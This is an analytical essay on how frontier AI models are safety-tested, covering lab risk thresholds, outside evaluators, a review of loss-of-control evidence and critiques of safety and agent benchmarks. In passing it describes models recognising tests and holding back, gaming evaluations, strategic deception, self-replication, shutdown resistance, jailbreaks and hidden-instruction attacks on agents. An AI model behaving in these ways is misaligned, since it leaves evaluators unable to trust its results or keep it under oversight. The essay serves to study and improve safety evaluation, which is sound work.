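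OpenAI released Astra 27 days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirms the rating, which means that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company strengthened its protections and restricted who could use Astra's most advanced hacking skills. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a group of testers would get access to these first, and a programme called Daybreak Blue would then extend access to more defenders.

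The highest rating on the scale therefore delayed and limited the release but did not prevent it. This fits the frameworks, under which release depends on whether the remaining risk is acceptable once safeguards are in place. But the decision then depends heavily on tests of the safeguards. Once a company accepts that a model is dangerous, another hacking score matters less than whether an outsider can get past the restrictions.

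Anthropic has sometimes added protections before test results required them. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* notes that in 2025 the company activated stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 while still unsure whether the model had reached the relevant threshold. In 2026 it judged that Mythos 5 met the CB-1 threshold but not CB-2, and introduced precautions in response to both judgements. The essay proposes formal warning levels between thresholds, so that outsiders could see why a company acts when a model has met one threshold but not the next.

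These precautions also affect ordinary users. Anthropic says on its *Claude Fable 5.2* page that it automatically sends many queries about biology or hacking to less capable models. Verified security teams and life scientists can apply for fuller access.

The sharpest disagreement about a threshold concerns AI research. In its September card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported that its internal measures did not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development. In early November METR published a separate assessment based on much more internal information. It estimated the speed-up inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3, according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews system cards in detail, agrees with Anthropic's decisions on biology and tentatively on misalignment, but objects to its decision that Mythos 5.2 does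 not reach the AI research threshold.

The objection is reasonable, because an estimate of 1.9 with a plausible range up to 3 does not show that the true figure is below 2. Whether Anthropic should treat the threshold as crossed depends on which way it decides when in doubt, and no additional benchmark would settle that. OpenAI acted on hacking as soon as it could not rule out the higher level.

### Counting the tests

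To compare how much attention each risk gets, we need a rule for what counts as one test. A reasonable rule is that a test has its own tasks and its own score. A test run on several models, or a hundred times, is still one test. A trial with human participants counts if graders score the results.

Even under this rule, the count is open to argument. The Future of Life Institute's inventory lists Anthropic's hacking tests in July 2025 as five groups of capture-the-flag challenges (with 15, 22, 9, 8 and 4 challenges), a set of three network ranges, and 39 challenges from Cybench, a public collection. That makes seven tests if each group counts separately, three if the five groups count as one, and 100 if every challenge and range counts. Anthropic was testing heavily for hacking, but according to the inventory it had no formal threshold at the time, so there was no fixed point at which the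 results would require action.

The next table applies the rule to Anthropic's releases of Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 and Mythos 5.2 in November. It includes only tests that the company or its outside testers identified publicly, so the numbers are minimums.

| Risk | Tests | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Firefox attacks, ExploitBench, CyScenarioBench, CVE Rediscovery | 4 |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Expert scenario ratings, team projects, SecureBio's DNA design test | 3 |
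| AI research | Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, Sunlight, LMCA | 3 |
| Loss of control | SHADE-Arena, LinuxArena | 2 |
| Manipulation | Simulated influence campaign | 1 |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | – | 0 |

METR, an outside organisation, chose and ran all three tests listed for AI research. Sunlight requires open-ended research and a written report, and LMCA tests conceptual reasoning. The SecureBio test also came from an outside organisation, but Anthropic ran it. Anthropic plans to drop that test, which would leave only trials with human graders under biology. The company also published scores for a test of designing proteins that bind to a target. The table omits this test because it measures drug-discovery skill at least as much as danger. Including it would raise the biology count to four.

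Few of these tests are fully public. The NanoGPT competition is, though METR uses its own version. Each laboratory's CyScenarioBench scores come from different tasks, according to a note on Anthropic's page, so some of the gap between Mythos 5.2's 76.3% and the 61% scored by OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber may be due to the tasks. Keeping the tasks separate prevents one company's leak from spoiling the test for another, but it makes comparison between companies unreliable.

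A count of OpenAI's tests based on one document would miss many of them. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate system card for GPT-6 Cyber, as well as addenda for other members of the GPT-6 family. Cards also change after publication. On September 22, OpenAI (2026) revised the Astra card to say that it had updated some of the alignment evaluations, and added the model's results on the new versions in an appendix. A count of the model's tests at launch could therefore differ from one made three weeks later.

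Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) arranges its evidence by threshold. The part on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons begins with the possible routes to harm, assesses the critical and tracked levels, and then reports additional fixed-question tests and independent external testing. About five pages deal with the critical levels, one with outside testing, and at most one with whether the model recognised the tests or deliberately underperformed. By late October, Argon was no longer Google's strongest model. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) introduced a successor and singled out its hacking skills.

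Counts like these also leave out evidence that does not come from tests. In its August risk report, Anthropic makes its case on misalignment through a chain of eight main claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely. Tests support some of the claims. Others rest on experience with earlier models, deliberate attempts to train a misaligned model, or monitoring inside the company. Anthropic therefore has a good deal more evidence than the two loss-of-control tests in the table, though much of it is hard for outsiders to check.

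### The UK government's tests

The UK AI Security Institute tests models from several companies, so it can compare them on the same tasks over time. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers chemistry and biology, hacking, autonomy and loss of control, the strength of safeguards, and social effects such as persuasion. These topics include nearly every row of the table of company frameworks. The institute tests safeguards separately from the models' abilities.

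Models improved quickly on some of its tests. The average success rate on apprentice-level hacking tasks rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to about 50% in 2025. On tests of skills relevant to self-replication, it rose from about 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. These figures are a year old, and the best models have almost certainly improved since.

The institute also published RepliBench, which breaks self-replication into four parts: obtaining resources, copying a model's files out of a secure system, getting the copy running on new computers, and keeping it running. RepliBench has 20 families of tasks, whereas Prandi and colleagues found no questions about self-replication in general benchmarks.

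A company can include the institute's findings in its own release documents. The alignment chapter of the Mythos 5.2 card, for example, has a section on the institute's testing, according to Mowshowitz's contents list. Adding up tests from system cards and government reports can therefore count the same work twice.

### Tests that the best models outgrow

A dangerous-capability evaluation is most useful when the model fails, because a model that cannot do the easier parts of a dangerous task probably cannot do the whole task. The developer can then release it with some confidence. Testers call this "setting an upper bound" on the model's capabilities. If the model passes every test, the upper bound remains unknown.

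In June 2026, METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, some of them centred on research, to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities (METR, 2026). The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested had solved before, and METR could not set a bound. To do so by testing alone, it would have had to develop more tasks of that difficulty. METR still thought that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model sometimes misread subtle instructions and, on an open-ended research task, made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on.

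Hacking tests are also becoming saturated. Anthropic had already dropped CyberGym for this reason, and CVE Rediscovery may not last much longer. Mythos 5.1 scored 78.3% on it and Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6%. Another gain of that size would take the score past 100%, so the test could not fully measure it. Models can also improve too quickly for testers to replace a suite in time. When Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview in April 2026, its model card described a striking leap in scores on many benchmarks.

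*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* found that Anthropic's case that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2 rested mostly on red-teaming with experts and non-experts. In those exercises the model lacked strategic judgement, did not produce expert-level ideas and gave poorly calibrated technical advice. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of was an RNA design task from May, three months before Mythos 5.1 came out. A count of biology tests would give the automated ones as much weight as the red-teaming, although Anthropic relied more on the red-teaming.

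### Ten days of access

Outside testers usually have less time than the developer. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had access for 10 business days and ran a small number of tests. Agents can now work on a single project for days. If one attempt takes three days, a tester with 10 days has time for about three rounds of running the model, finding out what held it back and trying again with better tools or instructions. Running many copies at once gives more precise scores, but testers still have to wait for one round to finish before they can use its results to improve the next.

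METR made up for this by relying mainly on other evidence. Anthropic gave it scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee who tracks the models' research abilities. METR probably learned more from this than it could have from two weeks of its own tests, but much of an outside assessment therefore depended on the developer's information. METR discloses the terms: the agreement was unpaid, METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit the text, and METR approved the final version.

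The schedule can also make a published assessment out of date. In November, METR (2026) released observations about Mythos 5.2 that it had made 47 days earlier, on September 23. METR considered the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It also thought, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. In the same summary, METR directed readers to its newer assessment for a broader view.

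### Models that recognise a test

Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. These behaviours can distort scores in opposite directions. A model that recognises a hacking test and holds back will look less dangerous than it is, whereas one that finds the answer file instead of breaking into the system will look more skilled than it is. Looking for the answer file is itself a kind of misconduct, though, and testers would want to know about it.

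In tests of propensity, a model that recognizes it is being tested nearly always looks better than it should, because it has a reason to behave well. Anthropic's August risk report lists among its limitations that this awareness may be more common, and models' covert capabilities stronger, than the company believes, and that relevant abilities could change suddenly as models grow.

If a model can recognise tests, testers will learn more by varying how realistic the tests are, or by comparing the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary use, than by adding more tests of the same sort. Ten tests that the model recognises can all give the same wrong result, and their agreement will make testers more confident than they should be.

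### How much would an attacker gain?

A weapons test is meant to assess whether a person would get further with the model than without it. This difference is called uplift. A model can answer every question correctly and still provide little uplift if the answers are easy to find elsewhere or if the main obstacle is laboratory skill.

The Mythos 5.2 trials come closer to measuring uplift than a question set does. According to passages that Mowshowitz quotes from the card, participants worked for 16 hours on a scenario about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect only bacteria) or rare earths. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have completed the task in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. If 16 hours is two working days, the model made the work about 7.5 times as fast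 by that estimate.

But none of the reports from these exercises has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model helped people produce a plan in two days that would otherwise have taken three weeks, but the graders doubted it would work. Anthropic found the model very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, and poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. Getting an unworkable plan quickly may be of little use to someone who wants a working weapon, though it could still help an expert who can spot the flaws.

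The estimate of time saved is also weaker evidence than it looks, because participants and graders had to imagine how the work would have gone without the model. A controlled trial would give the same task to a second set of teams without the model and compare the results, but that would require twice as many experts, who are scarce. Teams also reported practical problems with the software around the model, so the results may understate what a better-organised group could do.

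Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 does not reach CB-2, but complains that Anthropic has not explained what higher score would have changed its mind. The complaint is fair because each new model does modestly better than the last, and a company that decides only after seeing the results can dismiss every increase as too small to matter. Setting the score in advance would prevent this, though the company might then rely on a score that turned out to be a poor measure of danger.

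### The evaluation gap and the evidence on loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report* calls the general problem an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance on tests before release does not reliably reflect how useful or risky a system will be in practice. This differs from a coverage gap, which is a lack of tests, because a risk can have dozens of tests and still have a large evaluation gap.

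Bengio and colleagues describe the dilemma governments face when evidence of danger is uncertain. If they act early, they may entrench measures that do not work, and if they wait for conclusive evidence, the harm may come first. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. Companies can take this kind of precaution when they have a plausible safeguard ready. It is harder to apply to loss of control, where people disagree about whether the evidence shows a danger at all.

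Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, examined how good that evidence is. They selected 19 studies of eight properties that a model might need before it could escape human control. Three of the researchers independently judged each study on three points, and the majority decided:

- Construct validity: does the test measure the property it claims to measure?
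- Content validity: does it cover the whole of that property?
- External validity: do the results carry over to real use?

Each study received a rating of reasonable, doubtful or insufficient on each point. A single "insufficient" rating made its evidence "speculative". Otherwise, mostly doubtful ratings made the evidence "weakly plausible", and mostly reasonable ratings made it "highly plausible". If a study found evidence against a property, its label used "implausible" instead of "plausible". These labels describe the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability that people will lose control.

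| Property | Judgement |
|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (gaming the measure of success) | Weakly plausible |
| Agency | Weakly plausible |
| Pursuing the wrong goal in new situations | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Speculative |
| Situational awareness | Weakly implausible |

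Overall, Uuk and colleagues call loss of control "weakly plausible". Strategic deception had the broadest support, with seven assessments, but it was often unclear whether a model was pursuing a goal or following patterns suggested by an artificial prompt. Only two studies covered self-replication, and their results conflicted. No study had high external validity.

The review's result for situational awareness seems to contradict Bengio and colleagues, who report that models increasingly recognise tests. Several things could explain the difference. The review covers systems available up to mid-2025, and the best models have changed a great deal since. Its evidence also includes tests of what models know about themselves, where a model may have memorised the right answer, while recognising a test from clues in the task is a narrower skill. The judgement is also the least stable of the eight,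 since more generous scoring could change it to "weakly plausible" and stricter scoring to "highly implausible". The result is therefore poor grounds for assuming that current models cannot tell when they are being tested.

A model's ability to replicate itself can look advanced or unproven depending on the standard of evidence. A 60% success rate on the AI Security Institute's tests is strong evidence that models can do many of the separate steps in a controlled setting. For high external validity, researchers would have to show that a model could do all the steps on real systems whose owners are trying to stop it, and no responsible laboratory would run that experiment. Uuk and colleagues therefore suggest that there may be a limit on how good the evidence for the most dangerous properties can get, whatever the models can do.

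They conclude that regulators should not demand the same standard of evidence for every type of risk, because the evidence on loss of control would look immature by that standard even if the risk were just as dangerous as the others. However, if weak evidence counts against only testable risks, regulators have no clear way to decide that an untestable risk is small. The review partly answers this objection by asking for better evidence that is still safe to collect, from more realistic test environments, independent testers who can update their methods as models change, and monitoring after release. Uuk and colleagues warn that monitoring has limits, because people might not notice the most severe incidents or be able to reverse them.

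The sample probably leans towards alarming findings, because the researchers chose studies partly for their influence, and striking demonstrations attract more attention than null results. Even that sample supported nothing stronger than "weakly plausible". The review also leaves out gradual loss of control, in which people hand over one decision after another to systems that work well, until they can no longer oversee those systems. This can happen without any model deceiving anyone, so a test for covert behaviour would not detect it.

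## Which risks do safety benchmarks cover?

Safety benchmarks score harmful or unsafe behaviour instead of skill, so they ought to cover many of the risks that general benchmarks barely touch. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 of them in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*. They searched conference papers and preprints for the word "benchmark" together with terms such as "safety", "bias", "privacy" or "red teaming", then read benchmarks in batches until they stopped finding new practices. This method is good for identifying common practices but doesn't cover every benchmark, and the researchers treat their counts as indicative. The search terms include "bias" and "fairness" but nothing specific to weapons or self-replication, so the sample may over-represent benchmarks about bias.

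### Known and unknown risks

Yu and colleagues classified the benchmarks with the Rumsfeld matrix, a risk management tool that sorts risks by whether people are aware of them and whether people understand them. Understanding a risk here means having evidence of how things go wrong.

| Class | Meaning | Benchmarks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | People watch for the risk and understand it | 170 | Toxic replies to a fixed set of prompts |
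| Known unknowns | People expect the risk but do not fully understand it | 33 | New kinds of jailbreak |
| Unknown knowns | Other fields understand the risk, but safety testers overlook it | 5 | A self-driving system in unfamiliar surroundings |
| Unknown unknowns | Nobody has foreseen the risk | 2 | Harmful behaviour that emerges when models interact |

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules. Many of the 170 benchmarks use a fixed list of jailbreaks, while some of the 33 use software that keeps altering prompts until one works.

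The boundaries between these classes are blurry. AgentDojo and InjecAgent both test whether instructions hidden in emails, web pages or other data can hijack an agent, but Yu and colleagues classify AgentDojo as a known unknown and InjecAgent as a known known. One of the five "unknown knowns" is a paper about children's rights in big data, for which they marked the question about test data "not applicable". Classifying a few entries differently could double or halve the smallest classes, but the class of 170 would still be by far the largest.

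This focus on known risks may be reasonable, since they still hurt people and developers need to check that a new model hasn't become worse. But only 72 of the 210 benchmarks (34%) clearly state which risks they leave out. A reader could easily mistake a good score on one of the others for evidence of safety in general.

### Can a benchmark test an unknown risk?

A benchmark in the strict sense needs fixed tasks and a scoring rule, so its designers must decide beforehand what counts as a failure. They can't do that for a risk no one has imagined, so the count of two is poor evidence that researchers have neglected unknown risks.

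Researchers can, however, explore a model's behaviour and turn what they find into a test, which is roughly what the two exceptions did. In one, Perez and colleagues had a language model write large numbers of test questions. According to Yu and colleagues, this uncovered unexpected behaviours, including sycophancy and the pursuit of goals nobody had given the model. The other, LLMArena, tested how several models behaved together in a shared environment. Yu and colleagues cite it for problems that cannot appear when a model is tested alone, such as herding, where models follow one another.

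Once researchers have found such a behaviour, it is a known risk. Sycophancy is now familiar, and Perez and colleagues' work now consists of a fixed dataset of single questions. Developers may still not test for a known risk, as happened with OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o in 2025.

The five "unknown knowns" are a more useful sign of neglect because knowledge about them already exists. For example, machine-learning researchers have long studied how systems fail on data unlike their training data, but safety benchmarks seldom treat this as a danger. Benchmark designers could borrow such tests without having to predict new risks.

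### Pass or fail

For 166 of the 210 benchmarks (79%), the main or only result is the share of answers that pass or fail. This makes models easy to compare, but an insulting joke and working instructions for a weapon can each count as one failure.

Only 36 benchmarks grade how severe a failure is, and only 14 of those justify their grades with earlier research, industry standards or policies on AI use. The other 22 rely on their authors' judgement or a language model's labels, or give no reason.

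The justification for a severity scale matters because the scale affects which model looks safer. Suppose one model has ten failures at severity 1 and another has two at severity 5. If the grades are added as points, both models score 10. If each grade is ten times as bad as the one below, the totals are 10 and 20,000. Without a justification for the scale, readers have to guess which comparison is right.

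Most of the tests are also far simpler than real use. Of the benchmarks, 89% use fixed data and 68% test a single exchange, which cannot show whether a model gradually gives in over a long conversation. Some source of uncertainty is mentioned in 94% of the benchmarks, but usually in a disclaimer.

### Correcting scores for real use

A failure rate also leaves out how often people make the request in question. Yu and colleagues propose a simple correction:

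harmful answers per request = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests of that kind

They took refusal rates from AIR-Bench, the safety benchmark built from regulations and company policies, and request shares from WildChat, a collection of about a million real ChatGPT conversations. Their main table gives these figures for Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024:

| Category | Share of real requests | Refusal rate | Printed result | Recomputed |
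|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.0005 | 0.978 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.0014 | 0.951 | 0.00007 | 0.00007 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.0079 | 0.806 | 0.0115 | 0.0015 |
| Sexual content | 0.0593 | 0.848 | 0.0012 | 0.0090 |

For violence, the formula gives (1 − 0.806) × 0.0079 = 0.0015. The printed figure of 0.0115 is impossible because it exceeds the total share of requests that concern violence. For sexual content, the formula gives (1 − 0.848) × 0.0593 = 0.0090, over seven times the printed figure.

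The error appears in a revised version of the paper that also tests models from 2026. In that version's appendix, the two refusal rates are the other way round, 0.848 for violence and 0.806 for sexual content, which gives results of 0.0012 and 0.0115. The refusal rates and results seem to have been swapped between the two rows of the main table, while the request shares stayed in place.

With either set of refusal rates, sexual content replaces violence as the most frequent failure, by a factor of six or ten depending on the set. The paper's general argument still holds, because categories with similar refusal rates differ greatly in how often users would see a harmful answer. But if the appendix is right, the difference between hate and violence, which the paper uses as its example, falls from a factor of more than 160 to about 17.

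Yu and colleagues say the correction preserves the ranking of models. This is true within one category, where it multiplies every model's failure rate by the same number, but the ranking can change when categories are combined. Across the four categories in the appendix, Claude 3 Opus refuses 85% of requests on average and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model refuses 83%. When the categories are weighted by real use, however, Opus gives about 20 harmful answers per 1,000 requests and Llama about 14, because Opus refuses fewer requests for sexual content, by far the most common kind.

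These totals assume that real requests are as hard to refuse as the benchmark's and that WildChat's users are typical. They also count every harmful answer equally, but frequency alone is a bad guide to which risks deserve tests. Requests for help with a biological weapon are so rare that the correction would almost remove them from the totals, yet one success could matter more than millions of explicit stories.

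To allow for this, the researchers also multiply by severity. In an example about copyright, they estimate a medium-sized chatbot's annual legal costs from five factors:

- 0.6% of attempts to extract copyrighted text with a jailbreak succeed
- about 1% of requests are such attempts
- about 0.2% of successes lead to a legal claim
- the service handles about 3.6 million requests a year
- a typical award is $31,591

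The product is about $14,000 a year, which the paper rounds to $10,000. It is only an illustration, and at least two of the factors are doubtful. The 0.2% is the number of lawsuits divided by the number of takedown notices, but most copied passages would never prompt a notice. The $31,591 is an average on a logarithmic scale, which is lower than the ordinary average because a few awards are in the millions. The first error makes the estimate too high and the second makes it too low, and telling which is larger would require better data.

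Multiplying a model's rate of inadequate answers by how much people use it can also make the result largely a measure of popularity. In the researchers' trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 gave inadequate answers equally often (12.5%) in scenarios about suicide attempts. The estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as high for the OpenAI model, largely because many more teenagers use ChatGPT. That estimate would be useful to a public-health agency, but a parent choosing between the two models would want the rate of inadequate answers.

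### What agent benchmarks cover

Safety benchmarks for AI agents, which can delete files or send money as well as write harmful text, are recent. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) lists 40 that appeared between April 2023 and March 2026. Two date from 2023, 11 from 2024, about 20 from 2025, and the rest from the first three months of 2026. The next table shows how many have each risk as a main focus. The numbers add up to 49 because some benchmarks have more than one main focus.

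| Risk | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Several agents interacting | 9 |
| Corrupted memory or stored information | 7 |
| Autonomy and loss of human control | 6 |
| Privacy | 6 |
| Hidden instructions in data (indirect prompt injection) | 5 |
| Harmful mistakes with tools | 5 |
| Harmful tasks at a user's request | 4 |
| Breaking rules to reach a goal | 4 |
| Harm to the agent's physical or digital surroundings | 3 |
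| Lack of robustness | 0 |

Safety benchmarks cover loss of control fairly well, while general benchmarks almost entirely omit it. Six safety benchmarks address this risk, including RepliBench, SHADE-Arena and tests of whether a model resists being shut down. All six are from 2025 or 2026, so a count in 2024 would have shown a gap that has since begun to close.

Li and colleagues argue that the field concentrates too much on attacks from outside. They grouped the 40 benchmarks by what pushes the agent towards unsafe behaviour. In 13 benchmarks, the cause is something planted in the agent's environment, and in four it is a malicious user. Another nine test interactions between agents, and only six test for dangerous tendencies in the agent itself, such as scheming.

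The remaining eight have no attacker, but the task creates pressure or danger. ODCV-Bench, for example, gives an agent a performance target that it can reach more easily by breaking ethical or legal rules. If these eight count as tests of agent failure, the gap narrows from 17 against 6 to 17 against 14. Agents can also cause harm with no attacker and no unusual pressure, but few of the benchmarks test for that.

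Robustness is the clearest gap. An agent is robust if it still behaves safely when someone rewords a request, when it repeats a task, or when an earlier step has gone wrong. Seven benchmarks touch on robustness, but it is not a main aim of any of them. Li and colleagues recommend at least five rewordings of each task, repeated runs, and published margins of error.

The first author alone assigned the benchmarks to categories. Three language models then checked for mistakes and suggested no change to 99.1% of the entries, but they could see the original labels. Li and colleagues warn that this figure probably overstates how reliable the labels are. The zero for robustness also depends on the distinction between a benchmark's main focus and a secondary one.

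### Well covered but poorly measured

Seven benchmarks cover memory. The six devoted to it all test attacks, such as planting false information where the agent will later retrieve it. None tests whether an agent loses a safety instruction when it condenses a long history to save space, which can happen without an attacker. The three benchmarks on an agent's surroundings are all about household robots, so harm to digital systems goes largely untested. All nine benchmarks on interacting agents use simplified, isolated environments with a limited set of tools.

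Li and colleagues count 34 benchmarks in similarly simple environments and only five in more realistic ones. In addition, 24 benchmarks measure safety but not usefulness, so an agent that refuses every request, or is too incompetent to carry out an attack, will look perfectly safe on them.

Li and colleagues also argue that realistic tests reveal more danger. They compare unsafe behaviour in 50–86% of vulnerable tasks in the realistic OpenAgentSafety with a failure rate of 23.9% in ToolEmu, where a language model imitates the tools. Realism may well matter, but this comparison cannot show how much, because the two studies used different tasks and models, and the 23.9% is the rate for the safest agent in the ToolEmu study.

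### Do the benchmarks agree on which models are safe?

If safety were a single quality, different benchmarks would rank models in much the same order. Li and colleagues compared twelve models' results on AgentHarm (harmful requests from users), AgentDojo and InjecAgent (hidden instructions) and ODCV-Bench (rule-breaking under pressure). They measured agreement with Kendall's W:

W = 12 × S ÷ (m² × (n³ − n))

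Here m is the number of benchmarks and n is the number of models. Each model's rank total is the sum of its four ranks, and S is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. W is 1 if every benchmark ranks the models in the same order. If the rankings are unrelated, W averages 1 ÷ m, or 0.25 for four benchmarks.

For the eleven models with complete results, Li and colleagues report a W of 0.10, which is less agreement than chance would usually produce. Recalculating W from their published, rounded scores gives 0.15, or 0.19 after adjusting for ties. Both values are below 0.25, so the conclusion that the rankings don't agree still holds.

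The result depends heavily on one benchmark, AgentDojo, which accounts for most of the disagreement. Without it, W rises to about 0.57 for the other three benchmarks, compared with 0.33 expected by chance, though this is partly because Grok 4.20 comes last on all three. InjecAgent contributes almost nothing, because ten of the eleven models tie with no failures and the other, Grok 4.20, fails one case in 50.

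The AgentDojo scores are strange. Attacks reportedly succeeded every time against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only 40% of the time against Grok 4.20. Li and colleagues attribute this to very capable agents following all instructions, including planted ones. Yet the same three models followed none of the planted instructions in InjecAgent.

One possible explanation is that the AgentDojo scale was reversed. Li and colleagues calculated the attack rate as 1 minus the benchmark's "security" score. If that score already counted successful attacks, the safest models would appear to be the worst. Reversing the AgentDojo scores would raise W across all four benchmarks to about 0.56. Nothing in the paper proves this mistake, but anyone citing the 0.10 as evidence that safety rankings are unrelated should first rule it out.

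Even if the scale is correct, the two benchmarks for hidden instructions give opposite results. The best models resist every attack in one and none in the other, so a developer could truthfully report either result for the same risk.

### An attempt to fill the gaps by design

Most benchmarks start from one risk that interests their authors. For *ForesightSafety Bench*, Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead listed 20 areas of risk and 94 narrower categories, then found or wrote tests for each. Six areas concern harmful content and one concerns autonomous agents. Five more cover robots, scientific research, social behaviour, the environment and catastrophic risks. The other eight cover sectors of the economy, such as finance and healthcare.

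This benchmark adds several subjects that others seldom test, such as whether a model gives advice that would lead to overfishing or illegal dumping, and whether an agent stops when a person interrupts it. It also includes people's growing dependence on AI for decisions, a form of gradual loss of control.

Where no suitable test existed, safety researchers wrote initial test cases based on laws, technical standards, game theory and social psychology. Language models expanded these into more scenarios, and people checked the results. The "foresight" in the benchmark's name therefore means writing tests for dangers that experts already expect. Such tests can reduce uncertainty about those dangers, but they cannot cover risks that nobody has thought of.

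The number of scenarios is also uneven, with 3,403 for robots but 140 in the team's own tests of social behaviour. Those 140 are split equally among seven categories, so a single answer moves a category's score by five percentage points.

The same team tested many models across all these areas, so its results also help show whether safety is a single quality. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate of risky answers on social behaviour (22%) and catastrophic risks (12%), but the highest on robots (69%), where GPT-5.2 had the lowest (9%). This supports Li and colleagues' view that a model's safety depends on the risk, without relying on AgentDojo. Some of the difference may still come from how the team scored each area.

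Several scores are hard to interpret. The tests of catastrophic risks are written scenarios, and GPT-4o judges whether each answer is unsafe. GPT-4o was also tested, and it got the worst possible score for malicious self-replication, 100%, while Grok 4 got 0%. GPT-4o almost certainly could not have copied itself to another computer and kept the copy running. The score measures how it responds to a written scenario about doing so, whereas RepliBench tests the practical steps.

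For oversight, Tong and colleagues used GPQA, an exam of very difficult science questions, and treated wrong answers as a sign that a model might mislead a supervisor who cannot check its work. But a model can be wrong without being misleading, and the results also look faulty. Of the 21 models with scores, 14 had a "violation rate" between 74% and 79%, close to the 75% that random guessing would give on GPQA's four-option questions. Models as different as GPT-5.2 and Llama 3.3 are unlikely to have been guessing, which points to a problem with how the team presented or graded the questions.

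No area covers groups of agents or attacks on an agent's memory, the two subjects with the most benchmarks in Li and colleagues' list. The robustness category uses misleading images rather than repeated or reworded tasks. Scoring is mostly pass or fail, and the team leaves more realistic simulations to future work.

The jailbreak tests are probably also too easy. The team used five templates from a public collection, so developers have had ample opportunity to train their models against them. On science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave harmful answers 25% of the time when asked directly and only 2% of the time with the jailbreaks, presumably because it detected them and refused. An attacker who wrote a new jailbreak might get harmful answers much more often.

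## Why does testing effort gather where it does?

Researchers test programming, exam knowledge and bias heavily, but they rarely test whether an agent behaves consistently or can copy itself. They may favor subjects that are easy to write questions about and score automatically, benchmarks that bring prestige or customers, and risks that regulators ask about. Other subjects may lack tests because the tests cost too much, outsiders can't get access to the models, or publishing the tests would be dangerous.

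The best evidence for choosing between these explanations concerns social impacts, such as bias and energy use. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when they released a model and 248 later sources, 211 of which came entirely from third parties. They scored how much detail each source gave on each of seven impacts: 0 for no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result, and 3 for a concrete result with the method explained well enough for readers to interpret it. They also interviewed ten people who develop or evaluate models.

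### What developers report and what outsiders test

Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because a developer's report gets a zero for every impact it leaves out, whereas a third-party study is in the data only if it evaluates at least one impact. Of the 1,302 scores for developers' release reports, 873 are zeros, and the other 429 average about 1.7. The main problem is therefore that developers often leave impacts out, although they also give less detail than third parties on the ones they include. The scores measure detail, not quality, so a badly designed test can get a 3 if its designers describe it clearly.

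| Impact | Developers' release reports that mention it | Third-party evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 1,388 |
| Financial cost | 46% | 164 |
| Environmental cost | 41% | 154 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 35% | 386 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 33% | 465 |
| Privacy | 17% | 162 |
| Data and moderation labour | 8% | 0 |

The figures for financial and environmental cost are flattering, since a developer could score 1 just by naming the type of chip it used.

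About half of the third-party evaluations concern sensitive content, which anyone can test by sending prompts to a model. None concern the people who label training data and moderate content, because only developers know whom they hired and on what terms. Yet developers rarely report on these workers either, which Reuel and colleagues partly attribute to a lack of reliable methods. Such methods may be lacking for measuring psychological harm to moderators, but a company doesn't need a new method to publish what it pays them.

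### Tests that developers stopped reporting

If nobody has ever tested a subject, it is hard to tell whether testing it is too difficult or nobody wants the answer. Subjects that companies used to report on but no longer do are more informative. Those companies already had a method, data and trained staff, so difficulty is unlikely to explain why they stopped.

Reuel and colleagues found such a fall for environmental cost and bias. Their quarterly scores for release reports, weighted by the number of models, give these yearly averages:

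| Year | Models | Environmental cost | Bias | Sensitive content | Moderation labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 1.71 | 0.94 | 1.12 | 0.35 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.18 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.08 |
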